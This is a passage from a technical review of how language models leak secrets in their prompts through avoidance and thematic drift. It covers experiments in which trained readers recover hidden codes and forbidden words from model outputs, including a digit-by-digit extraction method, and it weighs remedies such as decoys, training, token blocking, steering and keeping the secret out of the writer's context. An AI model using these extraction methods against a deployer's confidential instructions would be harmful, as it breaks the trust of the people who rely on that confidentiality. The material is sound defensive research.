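Sonnet's stories revealed the secret differently. When told to avoid every association with its word, Sonnet fell back on a stock plot, and 10 or 11 of its 15 stories took place mainly in a lighthouse. The secret words for those stories included "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", Sonnet wrote about a hospital waiting room. If all 15 words are equally likely, a story set in a lighthouse rules out "lighthouse", and a story set anywhere else raises the probability of "lighthouse" from 7% to between 20 and 25%. An observer can infer this only by knowing what Sonnet usually writes, because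 nothing in the waiting-room story suggests a lighthouse.

This habit explains little of Sonnet's low score, since only 28 of the 420 questions were about "lighthouse". It makes the score more surprising, because in 45 to 55 of the 105 pairs, both stories were lighthouse stories. If the reader had only been guessing on those pairs, it would have had to get nearly all the remaining questions wrong to score 26%. So the stories probably steered away from their secrets even when they shared a setting.

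### What zero leakage would require

A model leaks nothing if the probability of every possible text $y$ is the same whatever the secret is:

$$P(y \mid s) = P(y \mid s') \quad \text{for all texts } y \text{ and all secrets } s, s'$$

Under this condition, no reader can do better than chance, however well trained and however many texts it sees. The amount of leakage is the average reduction in a perfect reader's uncertainty about the secret, in bits:

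$$I(S;Y) = H(S) - H(S \mid Y)$$

Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty before reading the text and $H(S \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards. Writing towards the secret or away from it makes $I$ positive. Never writing the secret word also makes $I$ positive, unless the model would never write that word whatever the secret was.

A score of 50% in the two-text test doesn't prove that nothing leaked. DeepSeek's average could combine stories that lean towards their secret words with others that lean away, much as GPT-5.4's results under the ordinary prohibition differed sharply between "entropy" and "copper". If a mild instruction gives scores above 50% and a strong one gives scores below it, some intermediate wording might give exactly 50% even though the stories still depend on the secret.

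Opus's short jokes, which the reader couldn't match to words, show how a text can pass the test and still leak. Opus told its joke about atoms only when it had a secret, so an observer who knows this could take that joke as a sign that the prompt contains one. (The two prompts also differ in other ways, so the secret itself may not be what changes the joke.)

### A missing digit

How much avoidance reveals is easiest to calculate when the secret is a single digit. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, and the model writes a list of digits, choosing each one at random, with equal probability, from the nine that aren't the secret.

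Before reading the list, an observer has ten candidates, or $\log_2 10 = 3.322$ bits of uncertainty. The first digit on the list can't be the secret, which leaves nine equally likely candidates, or $\log_2 9 = 3.170$ bits. The first draw therefore leaks

$$\log_2 10 - \log_2 9 = \log_2 \tfrac{10}{9} \approx 0.152 \text{ bits}$$

Each digit that appears on the list for the first time eliminates another candidate. After $n$ draws, each of the nine other digits is still missing with probability $(8/9)^n$, so the average number of candidates left is $1 + 9\,(8/9)^n$.

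| Digits written | Average candidates left | Chance that only the secret is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 36% |
| 40 | 1.1 | 92% |

If a model is told to hide one digit and lists digits drawn at random from the other nine, it takes about 25 draws on average for all nine to appear. The secret is then the only digit missing from the list, so a reader can identify it even though the model followed its instruction perfectly.

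To leak nothing, the model would have to draw evenly from all ten digits, including the secret one. The secret digit would then appear in 88% of 20-digit lists. Its appearance would reveal nothing, because every other digit would appear just as often, but the model would break a literal instruction never to write it. The model could instead write no digits at all.

Real models choose digits less evenly than this. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared plain Llama 3.1 models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions strongly favored "7" when asked for one random number from 0 to 10. Their lists of ten numbers most often had no repeats, whereas truly random lists most often have three. Avoiding repeats would expose a missing digit sooner. At the extreme, a model that used every permitted digit before repeating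 one would reveal the secret after nine digits instead of about 25. But if a model rarely writes "0" anyway, the absence of "0" is weak evidence about the secret, so the observer has to know the model's normal habits.

### A missing word

By the same calculation, a word's absence from a story is almost no evidence that it is the secret. If "violin" normally occurs five times in every million words, about 99.8% of 450-word stories would lack it even if the secret were something else. Its absence from one story therefore raises the odds that "violin" is the secret by only about 0.2%. An observer would need about 300 stories without the word to double those odds.

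In the two-text test, omission helps only when the *other* story contains what this one leaves out. If a fraction $f$ of other stories contain it, and the reader otherwise guesses, the score is

$$\text{score} = f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

For the word "violin", this is 50.1%. The reversed scores of 70 to 91% must therefore come from avoiding much more than one word.

Leaving out a whole theme helps more, but probably not enough to explain a score of 75%. If a fifth of other stories contained music, avoiding music would give a score of 60%. Reaching 75% would require the theme to appear in half of the other stories, and few of the secret words have themes that common. The stories must also differ in what they contain. For example, Opus's story with "patience" as the secret word is further from patience than a story about a baker would be, though both omit it.

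Leaving out a word can still reveal it when the request makes that word likely. If 60% of stories about a string quartet normally mentioned a violin, a story without one would multiply the odds that "violin" is the secret by 2.5.

### Secret numbers in practice

Fairoze and colleagues' experiment with secret numbers is close to the digit example, since one of their requests was for 20 random two-digit numbers. None of the eight models revealed the code in 160 direct attempts to extract it. But readers trained on the models' outputs recovered every two-digit test code from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as 82% of the four-digit codes from Opus and 44% from Gemini.

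These are the best results from 18 kinds of request and several kinds of reader, so a typical request reveals far less. The readers had also seen every two-digit test code during training, which a real attacker could arrange too, since there are only 100. The four-digit codes used for training and testing had little or no overlap, so the readers must have learned something more general.

Opus's 82% came from recovering one digit at a time. The reader inferred the first digit from a list of random four-digit numbers, then asked for numbers starting with that digit to infer the next, and so on. This reduces the problem to the easy one above. One missing number out of 10,000 can't be noticed in a list of 100, but only ten four-digit numbers start with 731, so a missing one is easy to notice.

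Avoiding the secret number doesn't by itself explain how the reader found the leading digit. This is even clearer with eight-digit codes, where a model could avoid one number in 100 million without anyone noticing. Yet the best reader always recovered the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's code, so the model must also have changed how often it wrote *other* numbers with the same first digit. Something similar seems to happen with themes in stories, where the model's treatment of things that resemble the secret also reveals it.

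Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leakage to avoidance, which they measure as

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{model writes the secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of digits. The value is 1 if the model never writes its secret and 0 if it writes it as often as chance would predict. A model with favorite numbers that don't depend on the secret would still average 0, because the secrets are random.

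Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked it more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This mostly reflects a gap between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation is 0.50, but three data points are too few to support a conclusion. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret slightly more than Opus did (0.69 versus 0.63) but leaked less.

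A better test of the explanation included other numbers of the same length in the prompt without marking them as secret. The story experiments lack this baseline, in which something is mentioned but not forbidden. Opus wrote the protected number between 2 and 11 times less often than the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it. The readers' guesses matched the protected number far more often than chance for four of the six models tested, but matched the other numbers only at chance. The result for the other numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the readers were looking for the protected number and might have done better if trained to find the others. The difference in how often the models wrote the numbers doesn't depend on what the readers were looking for, and it shows that protecting a number changes the output in a way that mentioning it doesn't.

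### Stronger wording, more leakage

If avoidance causes the leak, a more forceful instruction should make it worse. Fairoze and colleagues tested five wordings of the instruction with two-digit secrets. The table shows the share of digits that readers recovered (chance would be 10%).

| Instruction | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
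| Strict rule, with the secret at the end | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| Standard instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| "Keep it private" | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| Line in a confidential memory file | 4% | 8% | 66% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked the most when the instruction to protect the secret was most elaborate, and little or nothing when it was casual. Gemini 3.1 Pro both leaked heavily and suppressed the secret almost completely under every wording.

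The readers had trained only on the standard instruction, so part of the drop in the last two rows could come from a mismatch between training and test. But a mismatch can't explain why they did better with the formal policy than with the standard instruction. The figures come from only ten secrets, so small differences are unreliable.

Secrets can also leak in ways other than the avoidance of numbers. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave the models 178 requests from real users and a one-digit secret, then deleted every digit from the answers. A reader that compared the remaining text by meaning and style still identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Response length alone was enough to identify it 51% of the time. A control with shuffled labels showed no effect. It is unclear why the length of Opus's answers would depend on whether its secret is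 3 or 8, and suppression of the digit itself doesn't explain it. The result also seems inconsistent with their main experiment, in which open-ended requests leaked almost nothing, though that experiment used two-digit secrets and different readers.

### What the hangman proof covers

Holtzman and West cite a mathematical proof as a theoretical foundation for their findings. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, consider a game in which the model thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters. Models can choose a word in their hidden reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn. The next reply $y_t$ then depends only on the public conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the player's new message, $x_t$:

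$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Suppose the conversation has reached "_ a _ e", which fits both "lake" and "game", and the player guesses "k". The only correct reply is to show the k if the word is "lake", or to say that there is no k if it is "game". But the conversation is identical in both cases, so the model has the same probabilities for its reply and can't be certain to reply correctly in both. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such a model can't guarantee both that the conversation leaves the word open and that its replies always fit a word fixed at the start.

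The proof assumes that at least two words remain possible, that some guess would distinguish them, and that the rules allow only one correct reply to each guess. It also assumes that the word varies between games. A model that always played with "lake" would give consistent replies without any memory. Its replies in a single conversation would still fit more than one word, although someone who had played before would know the word was "lake".

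None of this applies to a secret in the system prompt, because the model can read the prompt at every turn, so its replies can depend on the secret. Baldelli and colleagues' remedy works the same way, giving the model private notes and putting them back into its prompt each turn. For the largest Qwen3 model, this raised the share of consistent hangman games from 12% to 100%.

Thematic leakage differs from leakage in hangman, where the host's replies must depend on the secret word for the game to work, so some leakage is unavoidable. A short story doesn't have to answer questions about the secret, and the proof doesn't rule out a model that writes the same range of stories whatever its secret is.

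### Do models have too little randomness?

Holtzman and West also blame the lack of randomness in current models, so the secret determines what a story is about. They describe this as a finite entropy budget, in which a model's text can't be more unpredictable than its input.

There is good evidence that training models to follow instructions makes their output less varied. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of choices for the next token, which is $e$ raised to the average entropy per token. This training reduced the number by a factor of two to five overall, and from 12 to 1.2 at the start of some texts. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) asked models for samples from known probability distributions, such as the number of faulty parts in an inspection. Sets of 100 samples from GPT-5.4 passed a statistical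 test on 15% of the problems and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%, while no model passed on more than 40%.

Taken literally, though, the budget argument is wrong, because sampling adds randomness that isn't in the prompt. For one set of trained models writing stories, Yang and colleagues measured about 2.2 effective choices per token. Over 600 tokens, that comes to nearly 700 bits of randomness, while choosing one of 15 secret words takes only 3.9 bits. But most of that randomness may affect wording rather than theme.

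In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that a model's wording can become more varied while its meaning becomes less so. They studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, and generated 16 texts for each story prompt. In the version trained to reason, the variety of words rose with training from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, but the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, so the choice of story can carry only about 1.4 bits of information. A model can therefore phrase its stories in many ways and still have little thematic variety in which to hide a secret.

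A simple model shows how much that variety matters. Suppose a secret shifts a story's resemblance to the word by $d$ standard deviations of the ordinary variation between stories. A reader who compares two stories by this resemblance, and knows the direction of the shift, scores

$$\text{score} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Opus's reversed score of 75% corresponds to a shift of about 0.95. If its stories varied twice as much in this respect and the shift stayed the same size, the score would fall to 63%, but half of the signal would remain.

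Nor does a lack of randomness always cause leakage. We can also write the amount leaked as

$$I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the total variety of the output and $H(Y \mid S)$ is the variety that remains when the secret is fixed. A model that always tells the same joke has no randomness and leaks nothing. The digit model draws as randomly as it can from nine digits and still reveals its secret. Leakage depends on whether the output changes with the secret, and randomness can only blur the change.

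Evidence from real models is mixed. Gonen and colleagues studied leakage when models were not told to avoid the concept. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely when raised. Most Llama models leaked less at higher temperatures, as the hypothesis predicts, but OpenAI's models showed no clear trend. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests a reason. In its account, training has already collapsed the distribution, and raising the temperature only samples from it again.

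The training stages of Olmo 3 allow a more direct comparison of variety and leakage. The table combines Karouzos and colleagues' measurements of variety, averaged over 15 tasks, with Fairoze and colleagues' measurements of leakage for two-digit secrets.

| Training stage | Change in variety of meaning (7-billion model) | Change in leakage (32-billion model) |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62% | +0.98 bits |
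| Pairs of better and worse answers | −4% | About 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | +0.52 bits |

The first two stages fit the hypothesis, but in the third, leakage rose although variety didn't fall. Even the first stage is ambiguous, because it also teaches a model to follow instructions, including instructions to protect a secret. And the plain model already leaked a lot. Its outputs left a reader with 2.91 of the original 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and the full training reduced this only to 1.37. (The two studies used models of different sizes, so the stages may not match exactly.)

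Holtzman and West suggest that a longer and richer prompt could mask the secret, but indirect evidence from Fairoze and colleagues suggests that extra material alone does little, at least for numbers. When they surrounded an explicitly labelled secret code with a short biography full of other numbers, recovery of the whole code barely changed, from 38% to 35% for Opus and from 49% to 45% for GPT-5.4. It fell to 3% and 1% only when the secret was also presented as an ordinary line in a memory file. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed at 60% even then. How prominently the prompt marked something as secret mattered more than the added material, which fits avoidance better than a shortage of randomness.

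The story results also support this. GPT-5.4 scored 42% under the ordinary prohibition and 9% when told to avoid every association. Its sampling settings were the same in both cases, so the instruction must have caused the difference. Low thematic variety probably makes a lean in either direction easier to see, but it doesn't explain the lean itself.

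## Whether leakage can be removed without harming capability

Trying to remove leakage can make it worse: a stronger instruction to hide the secret made GPT-5.4's stories far more revealing. The best measure of leakage is how well a reader trained on the model's outputs can identify the secret, because an untrained reader may score 50% on texts that still depend on it. Compliance, or how often the model obeys the prohibition, needs a separate score because a text can obey perfectly and still leak. A remedy should also preserve the model's general ability and the quality of its writing, since a model that answered every request with the same joke would leak nothing but be useless.

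How well a remedy can work also depends on whether the task needs the secret, and often it doesn't. Holtzman and West's financial assistant, which must hide its company's shortage of capital, uses phrases such as "running out of money" in a report on an unrelated topic. It could have written that report just as well without knowing about the shortage. But if a user asks whether the company can afford a new office, a good answer has to depend on the secret.

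In other cases, the forbidden concept is likely to come up, and the model must know it to avoid it. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities and must not discuss American ones. The chatbot has to recognise an American university when a student mentions one.

### Decoys and milder instructions

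Holtzman and West tried distracting the model with a second word, the decoy. After giving the secret word and forbidding the model to mention it, the prompt told the model to focus on the decoy and not to mention that either. In the two-text test, Llama 4's score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while the decoy scored 71%. For DeepSeek and Opus, the score for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points, to about 60%, and the decoys scored 58 to 74%. Sonnet was the only model whose leakage did not shift towards the decoy.

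Free guessing gave a similar result. Readers named the real secret in 12 of 75 trials (16%), compared with 44 of 150 (29%) for the same five models without a decoy. They named the decoy in 9 trials and never named both words in one trial. Holtzman and West take this to suggest that a model writes towards one concept or the other. But with so few correct guesses, there would be no overlap about 19% of the time even if naming one word were unrelated to naming the other.

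A bigger problem is that each secret had a fixed decoy, such as "copper" for "violin" and "Tuesday" for "lighthouse". An observer who knew these pairs could infer "violin" from a story that revealed "copper". To prevent this, a program would have to draw the decoy at random, independently of the secret. Random decoys would also make the stories vary more in theme, which would help make any remaining influence of the secret harder to detect.

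A decoy shapes the story in place of the secret. That may not matter when the user will accept any story, but it would matter if the user had asked for one about a baker. Holtzman and West didn't measure the effect on writing quality, and they used only untrained readers.

Other changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Describing the forbidden concept instead of naming it made no difference in Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment. Secret numbers leaked far less under a casual instruction than under a formal policy in two of the three models that Fairoze and colleagues compared. But a casual instruction is risky, because a model that doesn't treat information as secret may state it when asked.

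### Training a model to avoid a topic

Castricato and colleagues trained models to avoid any topic the system prompt forbids, which they call the pink elephant, and to discuss a permitted alternative. GPT-4 listed about 2,500 pairs of rival topics, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model then wrote conversations in which a chatbot ends up mentioning the forbidden topic, criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to remove the mention. The resulting dataset has 162,000 conversations.

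The original reply and its rewrite form a ready-made pair of a worse and a better answer. The method, *Direct Principle Feedback*, trains on these pairs directly by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y^{+}$ is the rewritten reply, $y^{-}$ is the original reply, and $\pi_0$ is the model before training. The loss falls as the model favors the rewrite over the original more than it did before training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its original behavior, and Castricato and colleagues chose a fairly large value, 0.5, to protect the model's other abilities.

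They tested the models on new topics, in conversations designed to draw out the forbidden topic. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned it directly or indirectly, and agreed with two human annotators on 94.5% and 98.5% of a sample.

| Model | Mentions the topic, no prohibition | Mentions the topic, with prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
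| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The prohibition did nothing useful in the untrained OpenHermes models, but after training it cut the mention rate by at least half. The training did little harm to capability. On MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversation out of 10, the larger model's score fell from 6.28 to 6.09 and the smaller one's rose from 5.19 to 5.28. Both models' average scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly.

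This result concerns compliance in models from early 2024. Newer models never wrote the secret word in Holtzman and West's stories, so they have little to gain there from this kind of training. Such training may even make a secret easier to find. Castricato and colleagues consider it graceful for the chatbot to say "I am not an expert in photography" and offer advice on still-life painting instead. That reply would give a user who had asked about photography a good clue to what the prompt forbids.

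### Training for independence from the secret

To reduce leakage itself, training would have to make the output depend less on the secret. One way would be to have the model answer the same request with and without the secret in its prompt, and penalise the difference between the two distributions. The standard measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It puts an upper limit on leakage:

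$$I(S;Y) \;\le\; \text{average over secrets } s \text{ of } D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

If the divergence is zero for every secret, the texts leak nothing, and even a perfectly trained reader can't guess the secret better than chance.

The target is strict because the divergence adds up over the tokens of a text. A 600-token story is guaranteed to leak less than 0.1 bits only if the average divergence stays below about 0.00017 bits per token. At that level, the secret typically changes a token's probability by about 1.5%. The rough formula for an ideal reader still gives a score of about 60% in the two-text test.

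Ordinary training seems to increase leakage, since Fairoze and colleagues found that it grew over the course of Olmo 3's training. Penalizing leakage could also teach a model to ignore parts of the prompt that should affect its answer. The model would have to learn to ignore only the parts that a developer marks as secret and that the request doesn't need. Tests of general ability would have to check that it still uses everything else.

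Making a model's stories independent of its secret also conflicts with keeping the forbidden word out of them when that word is likely anyway. If 60% of stories about a string quartet mention a violin, a model whose stories don't depend on its secret must mention violins in 60% of them even when "violin" is the secret. Holtzman and West tested only changes to the prompt, so their results don't show how close training could come to independence or how much capability would be lost.

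### Blocking words and turning down features

A program can enforce a prohibition without relying on the model to obey. Candussio and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in their Italian Taboo study, using 194 cards from the board game. In one, the program sets the logits of the forbidden words to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. It also blocks any token that shares a beginning with one of those words. In another, the program lets the model write freely and backs up only when the model completes a forbidden word or a variant.

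The deepest intervention acts on the hidden state. For each forbidden word, the researchers ran the prompt "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and picked the sparse-autoencoder feature that was most active on it. They did this at layer 29, about 85% of the way through Gemma 3 4B. While the model wrote, they changed the residual-stream vector $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,d$$

where $d$ is the average direction of the chosen features and $\alpha$ sets the strength of a push away from it. In this version, the prompt did not list the forbidden words.

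| Method (Gemma 3 4B) | Descriptions that comply | Card's word among Gemma's ten likeliest guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | 34.0% | – |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Blocking tokens in advance | 98.5% | – |
| Backing up after a forbidden word | 96.4% | 17.0% |
| Turning down features | about 56% | 21.1% |

Turning down the features reduced the model's use of the forbidden words, but far less reliably than asking it to avoid them. The descriptions still conveyed the card's word well. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the model lost access to some words but kept the associations around them. If so, the method would suit Taboo but not secrecy, because the associations reveal the hidden concept.

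Human readers also guessed the word more often from the enforced descriptions, though only eight people took part. Across the models, they guessed it from 38% of the descriptions written under a block, 31% of those written with features turned down and 23% of those written under an ordinary prohibition.

All of these methods affected the writing or caused new errors. Blocking tokens in advance removed an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of about 262,000. On one card, the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" led the program to block 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions. An observer could tell from such gaps that a filter was in use, and perhaps which one. Descriptions written with features turned down sometimes switched language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave away the word on the card more often when tokens were blocked, though the prompt had not explicitly told it to avoid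 that word.

The readers in this study tried to guess the word on the card, which the model was supposed to convey, not the forbidden words, so the results don't measure how much the text reveals about a forbidden word. Blocking would help little with secrets in stories anyway, because the models already avoid the word every time.

### Switching off attention heads

Entrainment heads, which make words from the context more likely, are another possible target. Researchers have tested how switching these heads off affects a model's other abilities, but only as a remedy for distraction, not for leakage.

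Niu and colleagues switched off the 36 heads they had found for questions about capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B. They then gave the model a few examples of corrected spellings or French translations and asked it to continue the pattern. The share of cases with the right answer among the model's top three or top ten tokens fell by 0.2 to 3 percentage points. The largest drop in top-token accuracy was 3.6 points, although they consider that measure unstable.

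On ten subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, the average score fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. Changes ranged from a gain of 2.5 points in US history to a loss of 4.9 in virology. Each subject was run only once, so much of that variation could be noise.

Liu and Chu state that switching off their shared group of heads reduces entrainment "without hurting the model's performance", but their averages over six models show a small drop in performance.

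| Heads switched off | Rise in the distracting sentence's log-probability, per token | Change in accuracy without the sentence | Change in accuracy with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – | – |
| Random heads, same number as the shared group | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Shared group | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |
| Separate set for each kind of fact | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |

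On prompts without a distracting sentence, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average, even though the search for the heads had penalised changes to the model's normal predictions. Most of that loss came from one model, Gemma 2 9B without instruction training, which lost 8.7 points. The instruction-trained models lost very little. Removing nearly all of the entrainment lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, so removing the last part of the effect did much more harm than removing the first.

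Zheng and Shi found that switching off the 80 heads from a search on mixed relations left the model's answers to other factual questions almost unchanged, while switching off heads from a search on a single relation did more damage. They suggest that a single-relation search also picks up heads the model needs to recall that kind of fact, while a mixed search favors heads that increase distraction across relations. Their tests used single-token answers, apart from a few simple tasks such as spelling correction.

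None of these experiments measured leakage of a secret or the quality of a long text. Entrainment heads may be the wrong target for thematic leakage, because they make the hidden word itself more likely, and the story already leaves that word out. The heads that Feucht and colleagues found to carry a word's meaning are a better target, but they are harder to remove without harming capability, because the model needs them to translate and to give synonyms.

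### Limiting what the later layers read

In their study of negation, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention without turning the heads off. From a chosen layer onwards, the final position could attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt.

In all six models, this change raised accuracy on negative sentences by 8 to 21 points at the best layer. Accuracy on positive sentences had almost reached its normal level by that layer, so the change reduced it only slightly. The harm may have been small because the first and current tokens already receive 64 to 80% of the attention from the final position.

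Writing a story requires more than choosing between two short answers. Later layers may need to attend to a character's name or the user's instructions, and the remaining 20 to 36% of attention supplies that information. The change might even bring the forbidden word back. In Rana's experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, the last two layers accounted for most of the suppression of the word, apparently by attending to the prohibition again, which they couldn't do without access to the prompt.

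### Subtracting the concept

Subtracting the concept's direction from the residual stream seems more precise, but the amount subtracted has to be right. In the earlier example, the secret "violin" adds 2 to the log-odds of an orchestra setting and raises its share of stories from 2% to 13%. A subtraction that lowers the log-odds by exactly 2 restores the original 2%. One that lowers them by 4 reduces the share to about 0.3%, and the rarity of orchestras then gives away the secret. The right amount can also differ from token to token.

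Running the same text through the model without the secret would show how much to subtract. But this makes little sense as a remedy, because anyone who can run the model without the secret can use that output instead.

Subtracting a direction also affects other concepts. In Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, the test is to add single features to the residual stream and measure what else changes. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along a feature's direction $d_f$, the change in a later feature $j$ is approximately

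$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, g_j \cdot d_f$$

where $g_j$ is the direction to which feature $j$ responds most strongly. Because a network packs many concepts into overlapping directions, a push along one of them usually moves others as well.

Duan measured how cleanly features steer a model, testing 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B. One score measures whether a feature shifts the logits in the same direction in different contexts. The other is the number of later features that change noticeably per unit of change in the logits. By both scores, some features steer much more cleanly than others.

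Simple statistics, such as how crowded the space around a feature's direction is, partly predicted which features would cause side effects. Choosing features by these predictions reduced side effects on new texts, but the benefit varied by model. In GPT-2 Small, the chosen features were more consistent and disturbed fewer other features. In Pythia they were mainly more consistent, in Llama they mainly disturbed fewer other features, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit was only partial.

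A developer could use such predictions to reject a "violin" feature if subtracting it would disturb too much else. But a secret can be about anything, and there may be no feature that cleanly represents it. Duan also tested passages of only 48 tokens and intervened at one position in each. Subtracting a feature at every token of a story is a much larger intervention, and these scores don't measure its effect on the writing.

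### Writing without the secret in the context

If the task doesn't need the secret, the simplest remedy is to leave it out of the prompt. One run of the model writes a draft from the request alone. A separate run, with the secret in its prompt, checks the draft before the user sees it.

The first run can't leak the secret, because the secret doesn't appear in $\pi(y \mid x)$, which the model computes. Each text has the same probability whatever the secret is. Such a run produced Holtzman and West's baseline stories, which were written with no secret in the prompt. The model's abilities and writing also stay the same, because the network is unchanged.

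The guarantee holds only if the rest of the context is also free of the secret. Earlier replies, summaries, memory files and plans may contain traces of it if the model wrote them while the secret was in its context. Castricato and colleagues had a similar problem when they built their dataset. The model that rewrote replies tended to leave the forbidden topic in when its context included the plan for the original conversation, so they removed the plan. They report no figures for the difference.

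The check can reintroduce leakage. Suppose that the checker rejects a share $r_s$ of ordinary drafts when the secret is $s$, and the writer tries again until a draft passes. Each permitted text then becomes $1/(1-r_s)$ times as likely as before, and the rejected ones never appear. The leakage from one text is limited by

$$I(S;Y)\;\le\;\text{average over } s \text{ of } \log_2\frac{1}{1-r_s}$$

For a single random digit, the checker rejects one draft in ten, so the leakage is $\log_2(10/9)$, or 0.152 bits, the same as in the earlier example of a model that avoids its secret digit. The table applies the formula to stories, assuming the same rejection rate for every possible secret. The last two rates are invented.

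| What the checker rejects | Share of drafts rejected | Most that one text can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Any story that contains "violin" | 0.2% | 0.003 bits |
| Any story that involves music | 20% | 0.32 bits |
| A story about a string quartet that contains "violin" | 60% | 1.3 bits |

Checking only for an uncommon word is therefore nearly harmless, but checking for the whole theme makes the avoidance conspicuous again. Leakage also adds up if an observer can request many texts. After 1,000 stories, the limit in the first row rises from 0.003 bits to about 3 bits.

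The checker should only accept or reject drafts. If it explains a rejection by telling the writer to remove the violin, the secret is now in the writer's context. If it edits the draft itself, the final text comes from a model that can read the secret. Even if it only accepts or rejects, a long delay or a refusal after several failed attempts could reveal to the user that the request came close to something forbidden.

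A check leaks nothing through the text if it applies the same rule whatever the secret is. With Holtzman and West's 15 words, the checker could reject any story that contains any of them, including the 14 that aren't secret. Similarly, a company could stop its assistant from commenting on the company's finances at all times, not only when money is short. But the assistant would then also refuse harmless requests.

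Restricting attention could achieve the same separation inside a single prompt. During the writing step, the program would set the attention scores for the positions that hold the secret to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Blocking only the word "violin" isn't enough, because attention heads may already have copied its meaning to other words in the prohibition. The program must also block every position that has attended to the secret, directly or through other positions. The writing step then runs as it would if the secret weren't in the prompt, except that the positions are numbered differently. A checking step could still read the whole prompt.

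Isolation doesn't work when the answer has to depend on the secret. The financial assistant can't say whether the company can afford an office without using its accounts, and the host in a game of hangman can't answer a guess without knowing the word. The developer can still limit how much of the secret reaches the writer. For example, one program could read the accounts and send the writer only "yes" or "no". The writer's answer can then reveal at most one bit about the accounts, however long it is. If the program chooses among $k$ possible messages, the limit is $\log_2 k$ bits. Keeping the rest secret makes the answer less helpful than one from a model that has seen everything.

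A separate checker could hold the list of forbidden names for the chatbot that must avoid American universities. This can keep the prohibition from shaping answers about British universities. But a student who asks about Stanford will learn from the reply that the subject is off limits, whichever part of the system enforces the rule.

### Is leakage a by-product of capability?

Holtzman and West suggest that secrets are hard to keep because attention gives a transformer such accurate access to its context. The same access makes the model useful, so removing leakage might also make it less capable.

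Some influence from loosely related context is helpful. Niu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its likeliest answers included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about the main language of Russia before it, the likeliest answers included "Spanish". The added sentence showed what sort of answer was wanted without containing the answer itself. A model that ignored everything not strictly relevant would lose the ability to use such hints.

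The head-removal results are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that entrainment is inseparable from capability. In Liu and Chu's experiment, switching off the shared group of heads behind entrainment did less damage than switching off the same number of random heads. If entrainment and capability were inseparable, it should have done more. Without the shared group, the models also answered better when there was a distracting sentence. Nearly half of the tendency to repeat the context therefore seems to be removable with little harm to capability. Removing the rest did more damage, which suggests that some of the heads involved are also useful for other things.

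However, these results are mostly about repeating words, while thematic leakage depends on carrying their meaning. Removing thematic leakage may harm capability, because the heads that carry meaning are also ones the model uses to translate. Liu and Chu also found that a sentence's influence on other sentences about the same topic grows with model size, as we would expect if it were a by-product of capability. So the claim that leakage can't be removed without harming capability is too strong for entrainment but plausible for themes, though nobody has yet measured thematic leakage and capability together.

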